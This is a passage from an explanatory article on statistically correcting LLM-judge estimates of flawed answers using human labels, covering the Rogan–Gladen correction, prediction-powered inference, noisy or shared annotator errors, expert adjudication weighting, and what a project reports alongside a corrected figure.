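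The figure of 6 out of 56 applies to the Rogan–Gladen correction, which uses human labels only to measure the judge's error rates. Prediction-powered inference also uses those labels to estimate the flawed share directly. With a well-chosen λ and enough labels, the method can't do worse than ignoring the judge, though the gain might be small for most of the 56 pairs.

When there are few human labels, even a good judge's error rates are hard to estimate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the share of flawed answers and the judge's error rates together, but allows each error rate to vary only within a 75% interval calculated from the human labels. These limits keep chance from producing implausible rates, but they introduce some bias whenever the true rate lies outside its interval, which should happen about a quarter of the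 time. In the paper's tests, the average squared error was up to 9% lower than with the other methods, and up to 30% lower when the answers were also grouped by the judge's confidence.

### When the careful labels are wrong

Mixed designs usually treat the human label as the truth. *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (2026) points out that this can fail if the text lacks the information needed to decide. If the labels are wrong, the method estimates how often the human would flag an answer. With rater A in place of the expert, the estimate in the example would approach 22%, however many labels A and the AI judge supplied.

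Corrected results can differ considerably depending on which annotator's labels are used. *AraCrypto-ML* (2026) used a language model to sort Arabic Facebook posts about cryptocurrency and corrected the totals with human labels. The model classified 23.3% of the posts as educational. The corrected share was 12.7% with the first annotator's labels as the reference, 24.0% with the second's, and 19.5% with the project's final labels.

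Mistakes that the human and the AI judge share are worse, because they make the judge look reliable. Suppose both overlook the same 50 of the 200 flaws and make no other mistakes. The judge then matches the human on every answer, so its measured error rates are zero, and every method here gives a flawed share of 15%.

Choi and colleagues show that a project can apply the Rogan–Gladen correction to the human labels too, if it knows the humans' error rates. It can then correct the judge's measured error rates, provided that the human and the judge make mistakes independently. If the humans' error rates are unknown, one label per answer isn't enough to determine the true share.

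In *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, Chew and Williams (2026) have experts adjudicate some of the human labels.

1. An AI model scores every item.
2. Raters label a random sample of the items.
3. Experts adjudicate a random part of that sample. They can look at most of the items on which the raters disagree, but every item on which the raters agree must also have a known chance of selection above zero.
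4. A statistical model predicts the expert's label for each item in the sample from the AI score and the raters' labels. Where an expert has adjudicated the item, the project adds the expert's label minus the prediction, divided by the item's chance of selection.
5. The project uses the resulting labels to correct the AI scores on all the items in the same way.

For example, suppose both raters accepted an answer and the model gives it a 3% chance of being flawed. If the answer had a one-in-eight chance of adjudication and the expert finds a flaw, its corrected label is 0.03 + 8 × (1 − 0.03) = 7.79. The answer counts as almost eight flaws, the same weighting as in the earlier example where an expert checked 100 of the 796 agreed answers.

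The result is unbiased even if the raters' labels are biased and share mistakes. In simulations and in a test on comments from Wikipedia discussions, the typical error was 10–17% lower than with the adjudicated labels alone, about the same reduction as adding 25–45% more adjudicated labels. Chew and Williams define the truth as whatever their adjudication procedure would decide, so a flaw that the experts also overlook stays hidden.

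### What to report

Readers can judge a corrected figure only if they can see what went into it. In the running example, a project that tested A on 40 flawed and 40 sound gold items could report the following:

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| The uncorrected result | A flagged 220 of 1,000 answers (22%) |
| The miss rate, with counts and an interval | 12 of 40 flawed gold items (30%; 18% to 45%) |
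| The false-alarm rate, with counts and an interval | 4 of 40 sound gold items (10%; 4% to 23%) |
| How the project chose and labelled the gold items | Random draws from this batch, until there were 40 of each kind; experts labelled them without seeing A's verdicts |
| The corrected result, with an interval that includes the uncertainty in both rates | 20% (about 6% to 34%) |
| The result if the experts also overlook some flaws | 22% if they overlook a tenth, 27% if they overlook a quarter |

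The last row is the corrected share divided by the fraction of flaws that the experts find. The project team can't estimate that fraction from its own data if the experts and raters overlook the same flaws, so it has to choose a plausible range. Missing a quarter of the flaws is not extreme, since both tests missed 24% of the cancers in the screening trial described earlier. When there are no validation data, Edwards and colleagues recommend repeating the correction with a range of plausible error rates and leaving out combinations that give impossible results.

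If the gold items came from another source, such as an older model or a set of clear cases, the project should report that. The table of alternative error rates above shows how much the source could matter. The project should also report what happened to unclear items, as Guo does.

The range may be too wide to base a decision on. A developer might release the model only if fewer than 25% of its answers are flawed, and with an interval from 6% to 34%, the developer can't tell whether the model qualifies. Having experts check 400 random answers would narrow the interval to about 16% to 24%, but that is enough only if the experts miss very few flaws.
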